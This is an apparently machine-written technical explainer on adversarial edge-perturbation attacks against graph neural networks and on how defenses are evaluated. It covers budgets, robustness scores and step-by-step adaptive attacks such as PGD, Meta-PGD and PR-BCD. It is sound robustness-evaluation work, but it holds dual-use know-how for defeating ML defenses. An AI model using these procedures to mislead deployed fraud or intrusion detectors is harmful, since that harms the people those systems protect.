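# Defenses for graph neural networks and how adaptive attacks break them

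## Background: how graph neural networks classify nodes and how edge changes mislead them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as accounts and their friendships or papers and their citations. Its most common task is to classify nodes, which it does using the properties of each node and of the nodes around it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery, and fraud detection and cybersecurity.

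Relying on evidence from neighbors is also a weakness, because anyone who can add or delete a few links can change the model's answers. From 2019 on, researchers published dozens of defenses that seemed to prevent this. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) attacked seven of the best known with full knowledge of how each one worked, and found most of them little or no more robust than an undefended model.

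### How a GCN classifies a paper

The standard example is a citation network. Each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper has a label, its research field, and a set of features, usually a row of zeros and ones showing which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a graph called Cora with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 vocabulary words and seven fields. They ignored the direction of the citations. For training they supplied the features of every paper but the labels of only 20 papers per field, and the task was to predict the remaining labels.

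Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), became the usual undefended baseline in research on robustness. Write the edges as an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. One layer of the GCN then computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I.$$

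The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node and starts out as the feature matrix $X$. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so a paper's own words count too. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\tilde{d}_i$, the number of neighbors of node $i$ plus one. The usual GCN has two such layers, and the second ends with a function that turns each node's row into class probabilities.

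The normalized adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ has the entry $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ for two linked nodes and zero for two unlinked nodes. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with roughly a weighted average of its own row and its neighbors' rows, though the weights need not add up to exactly one. These weights depend only on the graph and are not learned in training, so editing the graph changes them.

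A small example shows how much one edge can affect a paper's classification. Suppose that $HW$ gives each paper a single score, positive for "neural networks" and negative for "theory", and ignore $\sigma$. Paper $v$ has neutral text and scores 0. Its three neighbors score $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, and each has three links. An attacker adds a false edge from $v$ to a theory paper $u$, which scores $-1$ and had only one link before.

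| | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | 0 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| Each true neighbor | +1, +1, −1 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 1/√20 = 0.224 |
| False neighbor $u$ | −1 | none | 1/√15 = 0.258 |
| Result for $v$ | | **+0.250** | **−0.035** |

The sign flips, and the model now classifies $v$ as a theory paper. The false edge adds a neighbor from the wrong class and also raises the degree of $v$, which shrinks the weight of every true neighbor. Because $u$ has few links of its own, its weight is larger than that of any true neighbor. If $u$ had started with three links, its weight would have been 0.200 and the result $+0.024$, so the model would still have classified $v$ correctly.

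The numbers in this example were chosen so that one edge is enough, but real graphs contain many such nodes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that made a single change per target against a carefully tuned GCN. The targets were papers that the model had classified correctly, chosen to include well-connected and confidently classified ones. With the model held fixed, the most successful attack misled it on 32 percent of the targets in Cora and 35 percent in Citeseer, another citation graph.

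In a two-layer network, a node's prediction also depends on its neighbors' neighbors, so an attacker can change the prediction without modifying the node or any of its edges.

Averaging over neighbors is useful despite the risk because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Mujkanovic and colleagues measure homophily as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class, and report 0.804 for the citation graph Cora ML and 0.736 for Citeseer. When about four in five neighbors belong to the same field as a paper, averaging over them reduces the effect of that one paper's particular wording. This is how a GCN beats an MLP baseline, a plain neural network that uses the words and ignores the edges. Graphs with the opposite tendency, heterophily, need separate treatment. In a homophilous graph, the attacker's obvious move is to add edges between nodes of different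 classes.

### What the attacker can change and know

Attacks differ first in their timing. In an evasion attack the model has already finished training on the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the model learns from the corrupted graph. Formally, a poisoning attacker looks for a graph $\tilde{A}$ that solves

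$$\max_{\tilde{A} \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\right).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ holds the labels, each $\ell$ is a loss, and $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, which is the maximum number of edges the attacker may add or delete. The problem takes a lot of computation because each candidate graph requires training the model again. An evasion attacker solves an easier problem, where $\theta^*$ is trained on the clean graph and stays fixed.

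The two kinds of damage can be very different. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used a poisoning attack to change a quarter of the edges of Cora ML. A model trained on the clean graph was 85 percent accurate on that graph and 83 percent accurate on the corrupted one. A model trained on the corrupted graph was only 52 percent accurate, even on the clean graph. The attack worked by disrupting training, so the results reveal little about how the same model would perform against an attack designed for evasion. A defense needs separate tests against poisoning and evasion.

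Attacks also differ in their aim. A global attack uses one set of changes to make the network misclassify as many nodes as possible, while a local attack targets a single node. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), among others, calls global attacks non-targeted and local attacks targeted.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the data. Ngo and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with access to neither the weights nor the labels. Much of the literature assumes something in between, which they call the gray-box setting. Here the attacker has the training data and labels, trains a substitute model on them, and computes the attack on the substitute, hoping it will also work on the real model. An attack that moves from one model to another is a transfer attack. An adaptive attack,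 by contrast, takes the defense into account.

Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the training graph already includes the test nodes but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes appear only at test time. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed were designed for transductive learning, and that robustness research simply adopted that setting. The transductive setting suits poisoning because the model trains on a graph the attacker may have changed. Evasion fits the inductive setting better because new data arrive after training. Many studies still test evasion on transductive graphs, and this mismatch matters a good deal for claims about adversarial training.

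### Nettack and Metattack

Two attacks shaped most of the early defenses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a local attack that repeatedly makes the single edge or feature change that most pushes the target node toward a wrong class in a simplified, linear GCN. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack that flips one edge at a time according to the meta-gradient. This is the gradient of the attacker's goal with respect to the graph, taken through the whole training run of a substitute model.

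Nettack and Metattack both did serious damage to undefended models. On Cora ML, Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack reduced the share of target nodes that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90 percent to 1 percent. Its budget was generous, at the target's degree plus two. For a paper with three links, that allows five changes, enough to cut every true link and add two false ones. When the attacker could manipulate only five nodes from the target's neighborhood and not the target itself, 67 percent of the targets were still classified correctly. Metattack, with changes to 5 percent of the edges, raised the GCN's error rate on Cora ML from 16.6 to 24.5 percent. On Citeseer, the same budget made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the citations and used only the words.

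Both attacks also tend to link dissimilar nodes. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines Nettack's attack on node 200 of Cora ML, a paper with three links. Nettack deleted the link to a paper that shared some of node 200's vocabulary and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4 percent of Metattack's changes inserted an edge between nodes of different classes and 15.3 percent deleted an edge between nodes of the same class.

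A defender needs to do more than look for edges between dissimilar nodes, because dissimilarity alone does not make an edge harmful. In the same experiments, Zügner and Günnemann also tried a crude attack that used every true label to make random changes of these two types, cutting links within classes and adding links between them. With the same 5 percent budget, it raised the GCN's error on Cora ML only to 18.0 percent. An attacker who has to avoid the most conspicuous edges may therefore still have effective ones left.

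### Where a defense can act

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses by the part of the process that each one changes. Eleven improve the graph by cleaning or relearning $A$ before the averaging begins. Twenty improve the training, keeping the GCN formula but changing how the weights $W$ are learned, for instance by training on attacked graphs or on randomly altered features. The remaining 18 improve the architecture, mostly by altering the averaging step so that suspicious neighbors count for less.

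Some defenses combine ideas from more than one group, but the grouping still helps a tester find the mechanism that an attack has to get around.

### Who would attack, and what researchers test on

The literature describes several realistic attackers. Zügner and colleagues mention spammers who add false information to social networks, and a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster doesn't control. Wu and colleagues mention someone who writes fake comments to mislead a shop's recommender system. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), an intruder sends extra traffic from compromised machines, which adds edges to the graph that an intrusion detector examines.

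These attackers have less freedom than the usual threat model assumes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) objects that changing existing edges requires permissions over the graph. Large-scale rewiring can also set off alarms. A spammer can befriend strangers but can't end a friendship between two of them. It is unclear how much this limit protects a model, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found that even attackers who could both add and remove edges mostly added them. The white-box assumption is also unrealistic, because few real attackers know everything about a model. It is meant to approximate the worst case, which a general claim of robustness has to cover.

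The test graphs also differ from those in practice. Most research uses small citation graphs, where hardly anyone would gain from having a machine-learning paper misclassified. Ngo and colleagues note that most early attacks dealt with graphs of fewer than 5,000 nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues used only Cora ML and Citeseer for their main experiments, partly because most of the defenses could not handle much larger graphs. The adjacency matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, so an attack or defense has about 6 million entries to consider on a graph of 2,500 nodes and almost 29 billion on one of 170,000.

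Papers sometimes use the same name for different graphs. Cora ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges in the work of Zügner and colleagues, but 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges in that of Mujkanovic and colleagues. The second version has the same 1,433 features as Kipf and Welling's Cora, so it is probably the largest connected component of that graph. Two accuracies "on Cora" may therefore come from different data, and the quickest way to check is to compare node counts.

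## Setting the attacker's budget and scoring the result

A claim such as "accuracy falls to 66 percent under a 5 percent attack" means little unless the reader knows what the 5 percent is a share of and which nodes the accuracy covers. These choices vary between papers, so a tester has to make and state them before running any attack.

### Counting changed edges

The budget $\Delta$ limits how many entries of the adjacency matrix the attacker may change. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, express it with a norm that counts the entries in which two matrices differ:

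$$\lVert \tilde{A} - A \rVert_0 \le \Delta.$$

In an undirected graph, adding one edge changes two entries, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$. Attack budgets usually include only the entries above the diagonal, so that each edge counts once. Zügner and colleagues did this for Nettack, but they added feature changes to the same total, so altering one word of a paper counted as much as altering one edge.

It is easy to miss when an edge budget counts each undirected edge twice. Gosch and colleagues argue that earlier budgets were too generous, and give the example that 5 percent of Cora ML comes to 798 edge changes, while the average node has only 5.68 links. *GANI* (2022), a study of attacks that inject new nodes, lists Cora ML with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, which gives the same average degree ($2 \times 7{,}981 / 2{,}810 = 5.68$). But 5 percent of 7,981 is 399, so the 798 most likely counts each of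 about 399 undirected edges twice.

In their experiments, Gosch and colleagues use a formula that does count each edge once:

$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \epsilon \sum_{u \in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $T$ is the set of nodes under attack, $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$, and $\epsilon$ is the percentage. This introduces a different complication, because the percentage now refers to the links of the targeted nodes and not to all the links in the graph. Their test set holds a tenth of the nodes, about 281 in Cora ML. If those nodes have average degree, a budget of 5 percent allows about 40 changes. Five percent of the whole graph would allow ten times as many.

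Papers use more versions of Cora ML than the two in the previous section, and the same percentage budget allows a different number of changes on each. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) and *AHSG* (2024) start from the full graph. GANI and *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) both use its largest connected component, but the latter reports 1,405 more edges than GANI. GANI's figures also confirm that the smaller graph used by Mujkanovic and colleagues is the largest component of plain Cora.

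| Graph described as Cora ML | Nodes | Edges | 5 percent of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 2,995 | 8,158 | 408 |
| Largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 399 |
| Largest component, 2026 count | 2,810 | 9,386 | 469 |
| Largest component of plain Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 253 |

Some of the discrepancy may come from citation direction. AHSG notes that the Cora ML data are directed and need converting. Node counts alone do not reveal every mismatch, since Ngo and colleagues list Cora with 2,708 nodes, the size of the full graph, but 5,069 edges, the number in its largest component. It is safest to state the budget as a number of undirected edges alongside the percentage.

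### Why a global budget needs local limits

A global budget caps the total number of changes the attacker can make across the graph. A local budget caps the changes at each node. Most research on global attacks used only a global budget, and Gosch and colleagues object that this lets the attacker replace whole neighborhoods. Most nodes in Cora ML have fewer than three links. With 399 changes available, the attacker can cut both links of a two-link node, add three false ones, and do the same to dozens of others. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora ML with global budgets of 10 and 25 percent. Many of the nodes that the GCN then misclassified, and most of them by their account, had received more changes than they had links.

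They object that such a change may also change the right answer. If a paper loses both its citations and gains three in another field, it is hard to call a model wrong for moving it to that field. Nobody can settle this on a real citation graph, but on a synthetic one, where a known random process generates the labels and links, a researcher can work out which label the altered links support. Gosch and colleagues cite their own earlier work on synthetic graphs, in which making more link changes than the node's degree usually altered its correct class. A test that permits that many changes therefore counts some reasonable answers as failures.

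Rewiring without local limits also distorts training. Gosch and colleagues trained a model to withstand such attacks on the Karate Club graph, a small social network often used for illustration, and it learned to ignore the links almost entirely. When they trained with local limits, the model was robust and still used the links.

The effect on the measured score depends on the pool's size. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML, which was 82.5 percent before any attack. The local limit is half of each node's degree, rounded down. Gosch and colleagues built the LR-BCD attack to enforce this limit.

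| Global budget | Robust accuracy, no local limit | Robust accuracy, with local limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| 10% | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| 25% | 38.0 | 48.5 |

With a 5 percent budget, the local limit makes no measurable difference. By the estimate above, the attacker has about 40 changes and uses them to flip about 46 test nodes, so it has little reason to concentrate several changes on one node. With a 25 percent budget, the limit saves more than ten points. The case for local limits is therefore much stronger when the budget is large.

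Limiting changes to half a node's degree is also debatable. Half of one rounds down to zero, so the attacker can't change the edges of a node with a single link. The limit applies to both ends of an edge, so such a node can't serve as a false neighbor either. This would forbid the false edge in the previous section's worked example, which succeeded because the false neighbor had only one link before.

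Attacks on single nodes have always had a local budget, but there are several rules for setting it, and they give very different budgets for nodes with very few or very many links.

| Changes allowed for a target with | 1 link | 3 links | 40 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the degree, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| The full degree | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| The degree plus two, as for Nettack | 3 | 5 | 42 |
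| A fixed five changes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Zügner and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that a budget might not be enough to keep changes unnoticeable. They fitted one power law to the degrees of the original graph and another to those of the altered graph, and allowed only changes for which a likelihood-ratio test could not distinguish the two. This keeps the graph as a whole looking normal but does little to protect the meaning of any one node, since a paper that goes from two links to five hardly affects the degree distribution over 2,810 nodes.

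### From robust accuracy to a single score

A tester runs a global attack at a fixed budget, records the robust accuracy, and repeats this at other budgets to obtain a curve. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore ran several attacks and took the lowest accuracy at each budget, producing a curve called the envelope. The invented numbers below show why using several attacks matters.

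| Budget | Accuracy under attack P | Accuracy under attack Q | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 2.5% | 79 | 81 | 79 |
| 5% | 76 | 74 | 74 |
| 10% | 70 | 64 | 64 |

Attack P is stronger at small budgets and attack Q at large ones, so neither alone describes the model's weakness. The envelope, which is the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reaches at each budget, should never rise as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change 10 percent of the edges can change only 5 percent. If measured accuracy does rise, the search failed at the larger budget, and the tester should use the lower value from the smaller budget there too.

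The natural reference for the curve is the MLP baseline rather than zero accuracy, because people would stop using a model long before its accuracy fell to zero. The MLP ignores the edges, so it is a horizontal line on a plot of accuracy against budget. Where a defended GNN falls below that line, its operator would do better to use the MLP. The crossing point therefore gives the largest attack for which the GNN is still worth choosing. However, the operator has to choose between the two models in advance, usually without knowing whether an attack will come or how large it will be.

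Mujkanovic and colleagues condense the curve into one number, the relative area under the curve (RAUC). It measures the area between the envelope and the MLP line, up to the budget where they meet, and scales it so that the MLP scores 0 and a model with perfect accuracy at every budget scores 100 percent. Written out,

$$\text{RAUC} = \frac{\int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right)\,db}{\left(1 - a_{\text{MLP}}\right) b_{\max}}.$$

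Here $c(b)$ is the envelope, linearly interpolated between the measured budgets, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP. The largest budget in the test is $b_{\max}$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the envelope reaches $a_{\text{MLP}}$, or $b_{\max}$ if it never does.

The envelope in the table falls in a straight line from 84 percent to 64 percent at a budget of 10 percent. Suppose the MLP's accuracy is also 64 percent. The area is then a triangle with a base of 0.10 and a height of 0.20:

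$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.01.$$

If the tested budgets run to 15 percent, the largest possible area is $0.36 \times 0.15 = 0.054$, and the RAUC is 18.5 percent. If the test stops at 10 percent, the largest possible area is 0.036, and the same model's RAUC is 27.8 percent. Two RAUC values are therefore comparable only if they cover the same range of budgets. Running only attack P would have given an area of 0.01225 up to a budget of 10 percent, which is more than a fifth too large.

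The score also depends on the MLP. Suppose a careless tester trains an MLP that reaches only 60 percent accuracy, and the envelope continues along the same line to meet it at a budget of 12 percent. The area grows to 0.0144 and the RAUC, over budgets up to 15 percent, rises from 18.5 to 24 percent, even though the defense has not changed.

A single number also does not show the shape of the curve. A model that stays at 74 percent for every budget up to 15 percent has an RAUC of 27.8 percent over that range, well above the 18.5 percent for the falling curve, but the falling curve is higher at every budget below 5 percent. The full curve should appear next to the score because the model with the lower RAUC is the better choice for someone who expects small attacks.

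### Which nodes to attack

Researchers usually measure a local attack by the share of target nodes it causes the model to misclassify, so the result depends on the choice of targets. They often choose targets by margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A node with probability 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.5. A negative margin means the model already misclassifies the node.

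Most studies select target nodes as in the Nettack experiments, which used 40: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this procedure ignores degree. They selected 50 correctly classified nodes: ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten chosen at random.

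The high-degree nodes were hard to attack. In poisoning tests on three homophilous graphs, the attacks succeeded on only 5 to 28 percent of them, averaged over four undefended models. Nodes with few links or low margins were far more vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree exaggerate both the power of the attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

Part of this resistance comes from the budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five changes per target, regardless of its degree. Five false links outnumber the true ones of a paper that has two, but they make up only a ninth of the links of a paper that has 40 true ones. The gap might well be smaller under a budget proportional to degree. A fixed budget is reasonable where each fake link takes the attacker about the same effort, as fake friendships might, but a proportional budget is better for measuring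 what fraction of bad evidence a model can tolerate. Most nodes in a citation graph have few links, so including the ten best-connected nodes in a sample of 50 gives them much more weight than they have in the full graph. Reporting the results for each group separately is fairest.

Some papers restrict the targets by degree. *GARNET* (2022), which proposes a defense, used Nettack on nodes with 20 to 50 links in Chameleon and 20 to 140 in Squirrel, two dense heterophilous graphs. Both ranges include the average degree, which is about 32 in Chameleon and 83 in Squirrel by Ngo and colleagues' counts. But they exclude every node with fewer than 20 links, so the evaluation can't establish how well the defense protects those nodes.

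Attacking only correctly classified nodes also hides any clean accuracy that a defense sacrifices, because the nodes it misclassifies before the attack don't count toward the score. An MLP would score perfectly, because no edge change could mislead it. Any local score should therefore be reported with clean accuracy.

### Tuning the defense and the baseline

Researchers judge a defense by comparing it with a baseline model, such as a GCN. If they tune the defense but copy the GCN's settings from an older paper, part of the difference may come from the tuning. Ngo and colleagues compared tuned models with models in fixed configurations and found that tuning could change the results considerably. When they used the SGA attack to poison a GNN called GIN, the misclassification rates of the tuned and fixed versions differed by about 15 percent on average across attack budgets.

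It was hard to predict whether tuning would make a model more or less robust. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable, possibly because settings that extract more from the links also give an attacker more to exploit. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the models more robust. Because the direction varies, a tester can't simply correct for an untuned baseline and has to search the settings of both models with equal effort.

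Ngo and colleagues tuned every model on clean validation data, using five random splits of each graph and three runs per split. Assuming clean validation data can be unrealistic for poisoning attacks. Contrastive Adversarial Training makes this criticism of studies in which the attacker corrupts labels. It also applies when the attacker changes edges, because a defender whose graph was poisoned before training has no clean copy to tune on.

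Repeated splits also help show whether a difference in accuracy is larger than the variation between splits. Over three splits of Cora ML, Gosch and colleagues report standard errors of 1.9 points for the undefended GCN's clean accuracy and 2.3 points for its accuracy under a 10 percent attack. A defense's two-point advantage over the GCN on a single split could therefore be due to the choice of split alone.

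## Building an attack that knows the defense

A weak attack leaves accuracy high whether or not the defense works, so a tester has to design the attack around the defense's mechanism. Researchers studying image classifiers learned this several years before those studying graphs, after many seemingly strong defenses failed.

### The precedent in image classification

An attacker can change the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 several groups had proposed detectors to flag such pictures. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and evaded them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

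One detector was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for manipulated images. It caught 98.5 percent of manipulated images when the attacker had computed the changes on the unprotected classifier. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the protected classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes about 10 percent larger on average than those needed to fool the unprotected one.

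Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient while the inputs that fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, so the often quoted "seven of nine" refers to the defenses with obfuscated gradients, not to those fully broken. The other two defenses trained the model on attacked images and did not have this flaw.

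They distinguished three kinds of obfuscation and gave a repair for each.

| Problem | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable derivative, such as a hard threshold | Run the real step forward, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness when the model makes predictions | Average the gradient over many random draws |
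| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long loop of repeated computation | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop |

Most symptoms of this problem are easy to check on graphs. Something is wrong with the gradients if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a transfer attack beats a gradient attack on the defense itself, random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails, or a much larger budget does no more damage. Athalye and colleagues also expect an attack with no limit on its changes to reduce accuracy to zero. This test needs care on graphs, because an attacker who can change only edges cannot remove the evidence in a node's own features.

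By 2020 most papers proposing image defenses included adaptive attacks in their evaluations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, almost all of which had been evaluated this way. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it for the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense works unless the attack was carefully designed for that defense.

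### Six steps for graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted these lessons to graphs as a procedure:

1. Understand the defense. Find the part that is supposed to stop the attack, such as a filter that deletes edges, an extra term in the training loss, or a different averaging step.
2. Probe it cheaply. Try changes that worked against a related model, or a search that needs no gradients.
3. Attack by gradient. Begin with the fast gradient attack (FGA), which computes a single gradient and flips the highest-ranked edges all at once. Then move to a stronger method such as projected gradient descent (PGD). For poisoning, take the gradient through the training run.
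4. Repair the gradients. Change settings that make the computation unstable, and replace or remove components that block the gradient.
5. Choose a loss that rises when the attack is really succeeding.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimizer.

Step 4 is fair even though the tester attacks a model that lacks part of its defense. The tester uses this simplified model only to find the changes, then measures accuracy with the complete defense in place. Suppose a defense deletes every edge whose similarity score is below a threshold. The gradient for a deleted edge is zero, so it doesn't show how useful the edge would be if it got past the filter. Switching the filter off during the search gives every edge a gradient. The attack must still choose edges that pass the filter, or they will have no effect in the final test.

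Smaller problems can also make an attack look weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that dividing by tiny numbers spoiled some gradients, which they fixed by limiting the values. They also found that PGD sometimes needed a cap on the size of its gradients. For Metattack, the greedy poisoning attack, the Adam optimizer could be worse than plain gradient descent. These problems reduce the attack's damage without producing an error message, which makes the defense appear stronger.

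Some defenses take much longer to attack than others. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to build a first working attack against a defense that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, and three days against one that simplifies the adjacency matrix. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but coding agents have since automated some of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured how well language models could break published defenses against adversarial examples without human help. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as teaching exercises, but only 9 of 51 in their original research code. These figures date from March 2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

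### PGD: treating edges as fractions

An edge is either present or absent, so there is no small step from one graph to the next for a gradient to guide. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, solved this by allowing fractional changes during the search. Every pair of nodes gets a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that measures how far the attack has flipped it:

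$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} \le \Delta.$$

If the pair has no edge, raising $p_{ij}$ from 0 to 1 gradually adds one. If it has an edge, the same increase gradually removes it. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Set every $p_{ij}$ to zero, or start from the changes that another attack found.
2. Compute the attack loss on the fractional graph, and move each $p_{ij}$ in the direction that raises it.
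3. Return to the budget. Cut every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total still exceeds $\Delta$, go back to the uncut values, subtract the same number $\mu$ from each, and cut again, choosing $\mu$ so that the total is exactly $\Delta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically a few hundred times.
5. Treat each $p_{ij}$ as the probability of flipping that pair. Draw many whole graphs at random, discard those over budget, and keep the one with the highest loss.

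Step 3 is the "projection" in the attack's name. Suppose the budget is two edges and a gradient step has produced the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for four pairs. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 gives a total of 2.7, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting $\mu = 0.25$ from each value before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. The program finds $\mu$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

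In step 5, a random draw from these values always includes the first flip. About 23 percent of draws also include both the second and the third, which exceeds the budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues kept drawing until they had 100 graphs within it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can reverse an earlier edge change, whereas a greedy attack keeps every change it makes. But PGD optimizes a graph with fractional edges, and the best graph with only whole edges near that solution may be much less harmful.

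### Meta-PGD: poisoning through the training run

Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced for poisoning, keeps the steps above but computes a different gradient. At each step it trains a model on the current fractional graph, starting from weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta_{k-1}}(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

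where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It then evaluates the attack loss with the final weights $\theta_K$ and differentiates that loss with respect to every $p_{ij}$. Each $\theta_k$ depends on $\tilde{A}$, so the calculation has to follow the effect of an edge through all $K$ training steps. This is the meta-gradient that Metattack uses, but Meta-PGD can revise its earlier choices.

Meta-PGD sometimes made no progress when it started from the unmodified graph, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also started it from a perturbed graph that had worked against another model. Poisoning a model by computing an evasion attack and training on the result takes less computation, but they found that attacks that computed gradients through the training run almost always did more damage. Xu and colleagues had tried a compromise that alternated between updating the weights and updating the graph, but Mujkanovic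 and colleagues reported that it was even weaker than reusing an evasion attack.

### PR-BCD: attacking a large graph in blocks

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues put the memory needed for such an attack at about 20 gigabytes on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes. On arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, a single copy of the full matrix takes 115 gigabytes. Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), considers only a random block of pairs at a time:

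1. Draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random and set their values to zero.
2. Take a gradient step and return to the budget, as in PGD, but only for the pairs in the block.
3. Discard the pairs whose value is zero and draw new ones in their place. If more than half the values are above zero, discard the lowest half of the block.
4. Repeat. After a fixed number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the values of those that remain.
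5. Draw whole graphs at random, as in PGD.

PR-BCD's memory use grows with the block size rather than with the square of the number of nodes. This does not weaken the attack on Cora ML. With 10 percent of edges changed, PR-BCD reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy to 64.5 percent, while PGD reduced it to 66.2 percent.

The search covers a smaller share of the possible edges on large graphs. The arXiv graph has about 14 billion node pairs, so 500 rounds with blocks of 3 million would reach only about a tenth of them, even if no pair were repeated. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack need not try every edge, since many edges do similar damage. They also found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, so a tester should use larger blocks or more rounds until the result stops improving.

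### Greedy brute force: attacking one node without gradients

For a single target node the search is small enough to do directly. The greedy brute-force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues works like this:

1. List every possible edge with at least one end at the target or at one of its direct neighbors.
2. Flip each one in turn, run the defended model, and record the loss at the target.
3. Keep the most harmful flip.
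4. Stop if the model now misclassifies the target or the budget is used up. Otherwise go back to step 1.

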